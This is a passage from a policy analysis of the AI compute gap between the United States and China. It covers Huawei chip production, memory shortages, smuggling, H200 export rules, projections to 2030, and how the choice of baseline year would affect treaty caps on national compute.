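Prices also suggest a shortage. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard, put the price of the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan in September, up 20% to 50% in two months. The 950PR has the same processor dies and sold for just over 80,000 yuan, so most of the price difference probably comes from the memory.

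Huawei plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). But Huawei has no memory factory, so someone else would have to make it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip will run largely on Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

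### Are these chips Chinese-made?

Many of the chips in ChinaTalk's count have important foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei got around American export controls by buying the TSMC wafers through a shell company.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way, according to Patel and colleagues. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the Ascends in the table contain:

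600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies

TSMC could therefore have supplied the processors for all of them, but SMIC made some, and Huawei probably lost some of the TSMC dies in packaging or kept them for later. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the supply of TSMC dies to last at most nine more months.

"Chinese-made" can mean that a Chinese company designed the chip, that a Chinese foundry made its processor, or that all its main parts are Chinese. ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 H100e fits only the broadest definition. Few of the Ascend chips sold before 2026 could have met the strictest definition, because China was producing so little HBM. In 2026, the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM could meet it. Together they would total about 500,000 H100e if Epoch is right about the memory.

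The definition does not affect the size of China's stock. A finished Ascend in a Chinese data centre counts towards it wherever the dies came from. An Ascend with smuggled memory should count once, as a Huawei chip, and not again as a smuggled one. But the definition matters a great deal for production, because Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of how many chips China could make without foreign parts.

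### Do the chips perform as rated?

All these H100e figures are based on rated speeds, which no AI chip reaches in practice. Developers measure the shortfall by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into the model's calculations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for the main training run on Nvidia B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. In a later stage of training, the median MFU was 13.7%. A discount for Chinese chips should therefore reflect only how much further they fall below their rated speeds than Nvidia's chips do.

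Software is the main reason to expect that they do. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA, the software that lets programs run on its chips, for far longer and on much larger jobs than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

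Running finished models is easier but still takes extra work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, as a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original. Which features work depends on the version.

DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Its rating is about 77% of an H100's:

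0.60 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.78

On this evidence, the 910C delivers about a fifth less performance than its H100e value suggests. But this is one developer's result for one chip, and better software alone could change it.

Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs so that they can exchange data as if they were in one large machine, whereas Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* judges that the larger number more than makes up for the weaker chips. In H100e, the comparison is:

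384 × 0.77 ≈ 296 H100e

72 × 2.5 = 180 H100e

Linking chips can raise the share of their rated speed that developers get, because the chips spend less time waiting for data, but it doesn't add to a country's H100e, which already includes every chip. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, is meant to link up to 8,192 chips. At that size, it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data going to distant chips has to share links and may be delayed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how serious this is.

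### Models trained on Chinese chips

In 2026 several Chinese developers said they had trained models on Chinese chips. The best-documented large run is in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report on models from state-owned China Telecom. It describes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, or about 6,300 H100e. The team is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascends. It had to adapt much of the training software to the hardware. For example, it reserved processor cores on the host computers because a delay on one machine could hold up the others.

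Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on the cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips mentioned earlier. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It scored higher than GPT-5.5 but lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on two coding benchmarks. Meituan didn't name the chipmaker, and outsiders couldn't yet download the model to check it. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can handle a far larger training run than China Telecom's.

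Other examples are smaller or cover less of the training. The Shenzhen government says a cluster of 1,000 910Cs did the post-training, or later refinement, of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That doesn't show that the chips could have done the pretraining. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model trained on 224 Hygon chips, again after a lot of software work with the supplier.

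The failed R2 run is therefore no longer good evidence that Ascends can't train large models. But companies are more likely to publicise a success than a failure, and a finished model doesn't show how much computing time its training took. According to Tom's Hardware, China had to drop its demands that companies use domestic chips for training. Feng wrote in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

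A fair test would train the same model on both kinds of chip and compare the time taken. Comparing MFU figures from different papers is a poor substitute because teams divide by different peak speeds, even for the same chip. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's linked systems, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second, probably for one of the 910C's two dies. *Ascend to Science* gives 379 trillion per die. Dividing by the lower figure makes the same run look 7% more efficient.

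For now, the evidence supports discounting the 910C by about 20% to 25% when estimating how much useful work China's chips can do, though the uncertainty is wide. Applying the same discount to T-Head's or Cambricon's chips would be a guess. There is less reason to apply a discount when counting the stock of chips, because better software may later get more work out of the same chips. Taking 22% off all the Chinese-designed chips would lower ChinaTalk's total from 904,000 to about 705,000 H100e, still well within its interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

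## Where is the gap projected to go by 2030?

American companies are adding AI chips much faster than China can make, buy or smuggle them, so the most detailed forecasts show the American lead growing until at least 2028. How much it grows depends largely on whether the US and Chinese governments allow large sales of Nvidia chips to China.

Published projections compare Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's, all Chinese chip production with the world's, or China's stock of AI compute with America's. A cap on national holdings would need the comparison of stocks, which also depend on imports, smuggling and the chips each country already has. Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but China's stock at the end of that year will probably be about a tenth of America's.

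### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The most detailed comparison of Nvidia and Huawei is a model that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equal to 880,000 H100e.

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of the model's confidence intervals. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has nearly seven times as much computing power.

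For later years, the model calculates how many chips Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, since memory limits its output. The main input is the number of wafers that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, sets aside for HBM each month, which rises from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of this HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more of it. XMC, a smaller supplier, adds a tenth of CXMT's volume, all of it for Huawei.

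The model assumes that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started, so much of the memory CXMT starts in late 2026 ends up in chips finished in 2027. It also treats the wafer numbers as year-end rates. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's projected 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

On these assumptions, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. This share is not comparable with the 4% figure for 2026, which includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled and slower phone-type memory that the 1% leaves out. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's share doubles from 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 (about 120,000 H100e) to about 1% in 2028.

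Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

Huawei is projected to get much closer to Nvidia on memory but fall further behind on the chips themselves. SMIC, Huawei's main chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and probably won't be able to match their results before 2030. Nvidia can use denser manufacturing processes at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In 2027, Nvidia's best chip should have about 17.5 times the rated speed of Huawei's best.

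The 1% projection assumes that Huawei stops using phone-type memory, which is in half of its 2026 chips. Huawei's roadmap suggests this, but roadmaps can change when memory is short. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips with phone-type memory in 2028, each twice as fast as this year's, they would add about 760,000 H100e and raise its share to nearly 2%.

Nvidia's output is uncertain too. The model is based on Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, having 256 GB of memory. Early reports gave it 1 TB, which would use four times as much of Nvidia's memory supply per chip. If Nvidia made only 1 TB chips and they were no faster, its output would fall to about 25 million H100e and Huawei's share would rise to 4%. But a version with more memory would probably be faster, and recent reports point to less memory, as little as 192 GB.

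### Heavy smuggling and a memory boom

In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, and its output rises to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this flow implausibly large, since it would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. The smuggled memory would total roughly 2.7 billion gigabytes, about 13 times the stockpile Chinese companies built up in late 2024.

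Epoch makes only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and that 30% of them go to HBM, which is made from stacked DRAM. The total is well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million wafers, and the HBM share would be 18 times China's HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch treats the result as a scenario because the calculation uses the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications.

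The 12 to 18 million H100e that Huawei is projected to make in 2030 equal 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. In the model, Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year. If that continued through 2030, Nvidia would make more than 400 million H100e that year, and Huawei's output would be 3% to 4% of Nvidia's, about the same percentage as in 2026.

### An earlier forecast from the Council on Foreign Relations

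McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gave a high case in which he doubled his median assumptions. It put Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

| Year | Huawei chips, McGuire's median case | Huawei chips, McGuire's high case | Huawei chips, Epoch AI | Nvidia chips, McGuire | Nvidia chips, Epoch AI |
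|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | none | 10.1 million | none |

The 2025 case that McGuire presented as very aggressive turned out to be about right. He described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, although three months earlier Patel and colleagues had estimated Huawei's shipments at 805,000. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is halfway between his two cases.

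His forecast doesn't model memory supply. Its high case for 2027, four million chips with 96 GB each, would need 384 million GB, more than Epoch expects Huawei to get from Chinese HBM makers even in 2028. Huawei could reach it only by using a lot of foreign or slower memory. Even then, he calculates that Huawei would produce only 2% as much compute as Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

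### Chinese production against the world's

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other companies in both countries. McGuire estimated that Google's chips provided 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025. If the Chinese designer Cambricon had made 300,000 chips that year, those chips would have added 12% to Huawei's total. Including Google and Cambricon lowers the Chinese total from 5% of the American total to about 4%.

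World production can be estimated from the trend in sales. The computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months, which means it grows about 2.5 times a year:

2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5

At that growth rate, about 60% of all the compute ever sold was sold in the most recent year. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 12 million would then have been sold in 2025, and sales in 2026 would be about 30 million. Huawei's 880,000 and perhaps 140,000 from the other Chinese designers add up to roughly 1 million, or 3% to 4% of the world's new compute in 2026.

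This is lower than China's share of the existing stock under any of the earlier counts, so Chinese companies' share of the world's compute will fall unless they can import or smuggle a lot more chips.

### The case for faster Chinese growth

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated Huawei. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Huawei alone is now thought to have produced. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory would limit Huawei to about 300,000 chips in 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's current estimate. A forecast of 1% for 2028 may also be too low.

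However, most of the extra chips in both years came from foreign parts or from Huawei's switch to slower memory. Huawei can't rebuild its stockpile of foreign parts unless someone sells it more HBM.

A stronger argument for faster growth is that China already makes a lot of ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that it could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. Twenty million stacks would supply about 2.5 million Ascend 910Cs. As of September 2025, CXMT hadn't installed the equipment to convert its production lines, but Patel and colleagues considered the conversion inevitable and noted that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools. The disagreement is about how quickly CXMT can convert its lines and how many of the stacks will work.

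TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could double its wafer capacity while Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for its older manufacturing process. More wafers won't help much while memory is the limit. Packaging is more promising because Chinese firms have decades of experience with it and can still import many of the tools.

Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a far more advanced factory could. But the first Ascend chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its own, denser circuits two years earlier. LogicFolding therefore adds more uncertainty to forecasts for the 2030s than to those for 2028.

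Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, gives the most favourable country-level projection for China. In it, China's share of world AI compute rises from about 11% to about 15% by 2031, while the United States has slightly less than 70%. The 15% figure comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, so outsiders can't yet check the reasoning.

These shares are in gigawatts, which flatter China's less efficient chips. On the forecast's own figures, China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only 5% in H100e. Each Chinese gigawatt therefore has about 40% as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere. If that stayed the same, the ratio in 2031 would be:

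69 ÷ (15 × 0.4) ≈ 11.5 to 1

In gigawatts, the same forecast puts the US lead at 4.6 to 1. The conversion may still overstate China's relative compute. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, and Huawei plans nothing comparable. So even this projection, which is optimistic about China, is compatible with a US lead of more than ten to one in H100e.

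### The H200 rule

The production models can't predict how many chips the United States will let China buy. Nvidia's H200 counts as 1 H100e because it has the same rated speed as an H100, though its memory is faster. Three million H200s would more than double China's total stock, which ChinaTalk estimated at 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department published the detailed rule on 15 January 2026. The department previously presumed it would deny such sales, but now reviews each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Sellers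 must also show that exports won't reduce the production capacity available to American buyers. Each chip must pass independent testing in the United States, and those that enter the country on the way to China face a 25% tariff.

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimated that the 50% limit could have allowed as many as 2 million sales. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that. McGuire considered a larger scenario, in which China imports 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that China's own annual production could not match the compute from the 2026 imports alone until 2028 or 2029.

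Almost none of this had happened by November 2026. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. If "several" means five, direct deliveries totaled about 50,000 chips, less than 3% of the 2 million the rule might have allowed.

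Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the previous quarter but had since stopped shipping them, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She didn't say why, or whether the halt would be permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

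The revenue looks too low for the number of chips reported in Hong Kong. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such chips cost. At $20,000 each, the quarter's sales would cover only 120,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters or not yet recorded the revenue, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number of chips.

Beijing's refusal surprised American analysts most. McGuire thought China had almost certainly rejected the slower H20 as a tactic to get better chips, but when China was offered a much better chip, it still kept most of them out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery of the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it. The government seems to want companies to depend on Huawei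 where they can. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run finished models on Chinese chips.

Chinese companies want more AI chips. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, CNA reports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. McGuire puts the limit in those rules at a ninth of an H200's processing power. If the cards are at that limit, 3 million would add about 330,000 H100e.

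American policy could also loosen again. Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A million Blackwell chips would add about 2.5 million H100e.

### A forecast that missed

A forecast for 2026 by the researcher Erich Grunewald shows how badly such predictions can miss. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of this compute would come from H200s and about 25% from Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his forecast converts to:

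| Source | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Outcome or latest estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 imports | 480,000 | tens of thousands |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | up to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | unknown |
| Total | 800,000 | at least 900,000 |

His forecast of the total looks accurate because his errors on the two main components nearly cancelled out. He expected far too many H200s and less than a quarter of the Ascends that Huawei now seems likely to make. The actual total would still be inside his interval if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate.

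The number of H200s China would import was hard to forecast because it depended on yes-or-no decisions by two governments. China could import a million or more if both agreed, but very few if either refused. A central estimate of 480,000 averages these outcomes and isn't close to either.

China's total also depends on what counts as acquiring a chip. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong belong to Chinese companies, Grunewald's figure was too low rather than too high. If Beijing allowed all of them into the mainland, China's stock would grow by 600,000 H100e almost immediately, with no new shipments from Nvidia.

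### From yearly additions to national stocks

None of the sources projects the American and Chinese stocks year by year in H100e, but a small example can show how they might develop. It starts with the five American hyperscalers' 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China's 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips but not rented ones. Each year's additions, in millions of H100e, are assumptions:

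| Added during the year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American hyperscalers | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Chinese-made chips | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H200 imports, second case only | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The American figure for 2026 is slightly less than 71% of world sales, where 71% is the hyperscalers' current share of the stock. The American figure then doubles each year, which is slower than world sales have been growing but close to Epoch AI's projection for Nvidia. Chinese production grows slowly in 2027 because the foreign memory has run out. The 2 million for 2028 is Huawei's 1 million from Chinese HBM plus another 1 million from slower memory and other designers. Smuggling stays near its estimated 2025 level.

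The second case uses McGuire's scenario but starts it a year later, because the imports he imagined for 2026 didn't happen. It assumes that exports to China don't reduce American purchases. Neither case subtracts chips that wear out.

| End of year | American stock | China without H200s | Ratio | China with H200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 million | 1.8 million | 7.8 to 1 | 1.8 million | 7.8 to 1 |
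| 2026 | 34 million | 3.3 million | 10.3 to 1 | 3.3 million | 10.3 to 1 |
| 2027 | 74 million | 5.0 million | 14.8 to 1 | 8.0 million | 9.3 to 1 |
| 2028 | 154 million | 7.5 million | 20.5 to 1 | 15.0 million | 10.3 to 1 |

Without H200 imports, China's stock of AI compute more than quadruples in three years, but the American lead still grows from 8:1 to about 20:1. With imports, China ends up with twice as much compute as it would without them, but this only keeps the ratio near 10:1.

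The ratio changes because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Each year's ratio is a weighted average of the previous ratio and the ratio of that year's additions. The weights are the shares of China's stock that are old and new. For 2028 without H200s, the Americans add 80 million and China adds 2.5 million, a ratio of 32 to 1:

14.8 × (5.0 ÷ 7.5) + 32 × (2.5 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 20.5

If both countries' additions kept growing at the same rate, the old stock would make up a smaller share of the total each year, and the stock ratio would approach 32 to 1. Scrapping old chips would speed this up.

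Errors in the starting figures also matter less over time. If China's stock at the end of 2025 was 2.8 million instead of 1.8 million, the ratio that year would be 5 to 1 instead of 7.8 to 1. By the end of 2028, the same extra million would make the ratio 18 to 1 instead of 20.5 to 1. Errors in the assumed yearly additions matter more over time, because they accumulate.

Rented chips are harder to project. King estimated in May 2026 that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's total by over 60%. The November rule on remote access is meant to stop much of this. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. At about $40,000 per B300, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or roughly 3 to 4 million H100e. Some of that revenue comes from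 other equipment, and not all of the compute would have gone to Chinese tenants, but the forecast suggests that the rented pool could have grown very quickly without the rule. Kress expects other customers to buy the chips instead, so some of this compute may move to the American side.

### Tying exports to a compute ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose that the United States use the stock ratio to decide how many chips China may buy. It would sell only chips about as good as those China can make in large numbers, and it would limit the quantity to preserve a fixed American lead. They put the present ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would leave room for some exports. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

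In the example, the American stock at the end of 2026 is 34 million H100e and China's is 3.3 million. A target of 9 to 1 would allow:

34 ÷ 9 − 3.3 ≈ 0.5 million H100e of exports

Moolenaar's limit would allow only 100,000. If officials also counted about 1.2 million rented H100e as Chinese, the ratio would already be below 8 to 1 and none of these targets would allow any sales. The permitted exports are a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest error in the estimate of China's stock can reduce them to zero or double them.

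As the American stock grows, the same ratio allows China much more compute. By the end of 2028, a target of 9 to 1 would let China hold 17 million H100e, leaving room for nearly 10 million H100e of imports over the period, more than in McGuire's scenario. Phillips-Robins and Tan do, however, want the government to tighten its rules over time.

Phillips-Robins and Tan also say the ratio would be hard to keep up to date. Moolenaar suggested a yearly estimate from the American intelligence agencies, but these agencies aren't well suited to commercial research. An error would affect a whole year of sales, and the chips would stay in use for several years after it was corrected. They conclude that policymakers must decide which mistake they would rather make, choosing a cautious ratio if they fear selling too much and allowing more sales if they are more worried about hurting American companies.

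### What could slow American growth?

The projection depends more on the assumption that American additions of compute double every year than on any assumption about China. Doubling until 2028 requires memory, electricity and money, any of which could run short.

Memory limits Nvidia as well as Huawei. Nvidia's suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share of the world's HBM to fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027. The supply of advanced lithography machines is another limit. Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 of the most advanced machines will exist by 2031 and could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. It forecasts 373 GW of AI compute worldwide, which would require almost half of the machines' capacity. It expects annual growth in the world's AI compute, measured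 in gigawatts, to slow from about 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031.

The American share of that forecast is about 250 GW, or roughly 200 sites the size of Colossus 2. The world total at the start of 2026 was about 30 GW. If the United States couldn't supply the electricity, American companies could put more of their chips abroad, so a power shortage would reduce the stock of chips in the United States more than the stock American companies own.

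Money may be the tightest of the three. A B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so one H100e costs $16,000:

2026: 20 million × $16,000 = $320 billion

2028: 80 million × $16,000 = $1.28 trillion

This covers only the chips, not buildings or power. Newer chips will cost less for the same speed, but that cost would have to fall by three quarters in two years to keep total chip spending at its 2026 level. American cloud companies do have far more to spend than their Chinese competitors. McGuire put their investment in AI data centres at seven times that of Chinese companies and cited a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027.

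Slower American growth would reduce the projected lead. If American additions grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the ratio at the end of 2028 would be about 14.5 to 1 without H200 imports and 7 to 1 with them. If additions stayed at 20 million a year, the ratio would be about 10 to 1 without imports, still higher than at the end of 2025.

Projections for 2030 vary widely. Suppose China imports no H200s but its memory makers do very well, so that it adds 6 million H100e in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch's optimistic range. Its stock would reach 28.5 million. If American additions kept doubling, the American stock would be 634 million, 22 times China's. If they levelled off at 80 million a year after 2028, the American stock would be 314 million, 11 times China's. In that case the United States would be adding only about five times as much compute as China in 2030, so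 the ratio would keep falling in the following years.

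## Which baseline year would favour which country?

American companies are adding AI chips faster than Chinese companies, so until about 2028 a later baseline date would usually give the United States a larger share. An earlier date would favour China, but a freeze at old levels would force both countries to switch off most of their chips. Neither government has published a preferred date, so we can only infer their preferences from their interests.

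### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. A baseline one year old would then permit:

1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of the current stock

A baseline two years old would permit 16% of current AI compute, and one three years old about 6%. Even a baseline three months old would permit only 80%. These figures are based on slower growth than the recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so a freeze at the level of a year earlier would have left a third of it running.

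The table applies a freeze at end-2025 levels to the stocks projected earlier. As before, the American figures cover only the five hyperscalers, and the projections assume China imports no H200s.

| Freeze takes effect | US switches off (H100e) | China switches off (H100e) | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20 million (59%) | 1.5 million (45%) | 10.3 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
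| End of 2027 | 60 million (81%) | 3.2 million (64%) | 14.8 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| End of 2028 | 140 million (91%) | 5.7 million (76%) | 20.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |

In the middle row, China loses almost two thirds of its capacity but becomes much stronger relative to the United States. If China had imported H200s on the scale McGuire imagined, it would have 8 million H100e by the end of 2027. The freeze would then remove 78% of that capacity and improve the ratio only from 9.3 to 7.8.

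At this year's chip prices, the 60 million H100e that American companies would switch off are worth nearly $1 trillion. That is about what companies and governments worldwide will spend on data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Whether the absolute loss or the change in ratio matters more depends on the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt dangerous AI development, argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not just their share of the total. By similar reasoning, a treaty meant to slow AI everywhere could succeed with an old baseline even if the ratio stayed the same. A government worried mainly about its rival would care more about the ratio.

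### Four dates under three forms of cap

Suppose a treaty enters into force at the end of 2027, when the United States has 74 million H100e and China has 5 million. The table shows what each country could hold under four baseline dates. The fixed ratio applies the ratio at the baseline date to the American stock when the cap starts. The common ceiling limits both countries to the American level at the baseline date. With the last date, the cap does not start until the end of 2028.

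| Baseline date | Freeze: US / China (million H100e) | Fixed ratio: US / China (million H100e) | Common ceiling (million H100e each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (invented figures) | 0.2 / 0.1 | 74 / 37 | 0.2 |
| End of 2025 | 14 / 1.8 | 74 / 9.5 | 14 |
| Entry into force, end of 2027 | 74 / 5.0 | 74 / 5.0 | 74 |
| End of 2028 | 154 / 7.5 | 154 / 7.5 | 154 |

The figures for early 2022 are invented because nobody has a reliable count. Cumulative sales reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's growth rates imply totals of about 6.7 million a year earlier and 1.7 million at the end of 2023. The stock in early 2022 must have been far smaller, but Epoch AI's sales data begin that year and at first cover only Nvidia.

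A freeze at early-2022 levels would be close to a ban on large-scale AI, since both countries would have to switch off at least 98% of their chips. A treaty based on the early-2022 ratio is more realistic because neither country would have to return to its early-2022 quantities. With a ratio of 2 to 1, China could hold 37 million H100e, more than seven times its stock in 2027. This limit depends heavily on the estimate of the early-2022 ratio. If China had 40% of the world's AI compute in early 2022, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated from a small sample, the American lead was at most 1.5 to 1, and China could hold at least 49 million. If the lead was 4 to 1, China could hold 18.5 million.

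China couldn't fill such an allowance soon. It would need another 32 million H100e to reach 37 million, and in the projection without H200s it adds only 2.5 million in 2028. At that pace, filling the allowance would take about 13 years. The early-2022 ratio would therefore benefit China much more if the treaty also let it buy foreign chips.

With the end of 2025 as the baseline, a freeze would improve China's ratio but cut its capacity. A fixed ratio would let China nearly double its stock without requiring American cuts, so China would clearly prefer that to a freeze. The United States would probably prefer the ratio too, because it would lose 60 million H100e under a freeze. A baseline at entry into force would be better still for the United States, because it could keep everything it has built and China would be limited to 5 million H100e.

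An early date would also be worse for the United States under a common ceiling. A ceiling of 14 million H100e, the American level at the end of 2025, would force the United States to give up 60 million while leaving China room to grow. The American lead would immediately shrink from almost 15 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A ceiling of 74 million would force no cuts, and the United States would keep its lead until China could build up to the ceiling.

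Under a common ceiling, the baseline year matters only if negotiators derive the ceiling from a country's compute stock, which they don't have to do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight treaty proposals. Four set limits on training runs, and three of those also prohibit or regulate hardware above some processing speed. Each limit is a single number that applies to everyone, so none depends on a baseline year.

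The United States would have strategic as well as commercial reasons to resist equal limits on national compute stocks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops developing AI and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up in 12 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what China could do, but they suggest that a treaty giving China parity would need much better inspections than one preserving a large American lead.

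Under a freeze or a fixed ratio, moving the baseline from 2027 to 2028 would favour the United States, though only slightly if China imported many H200s. Waiting until 2030 might help China if American compute additions levelled off and Chinese memory makers did very well.

### Ratios without a date

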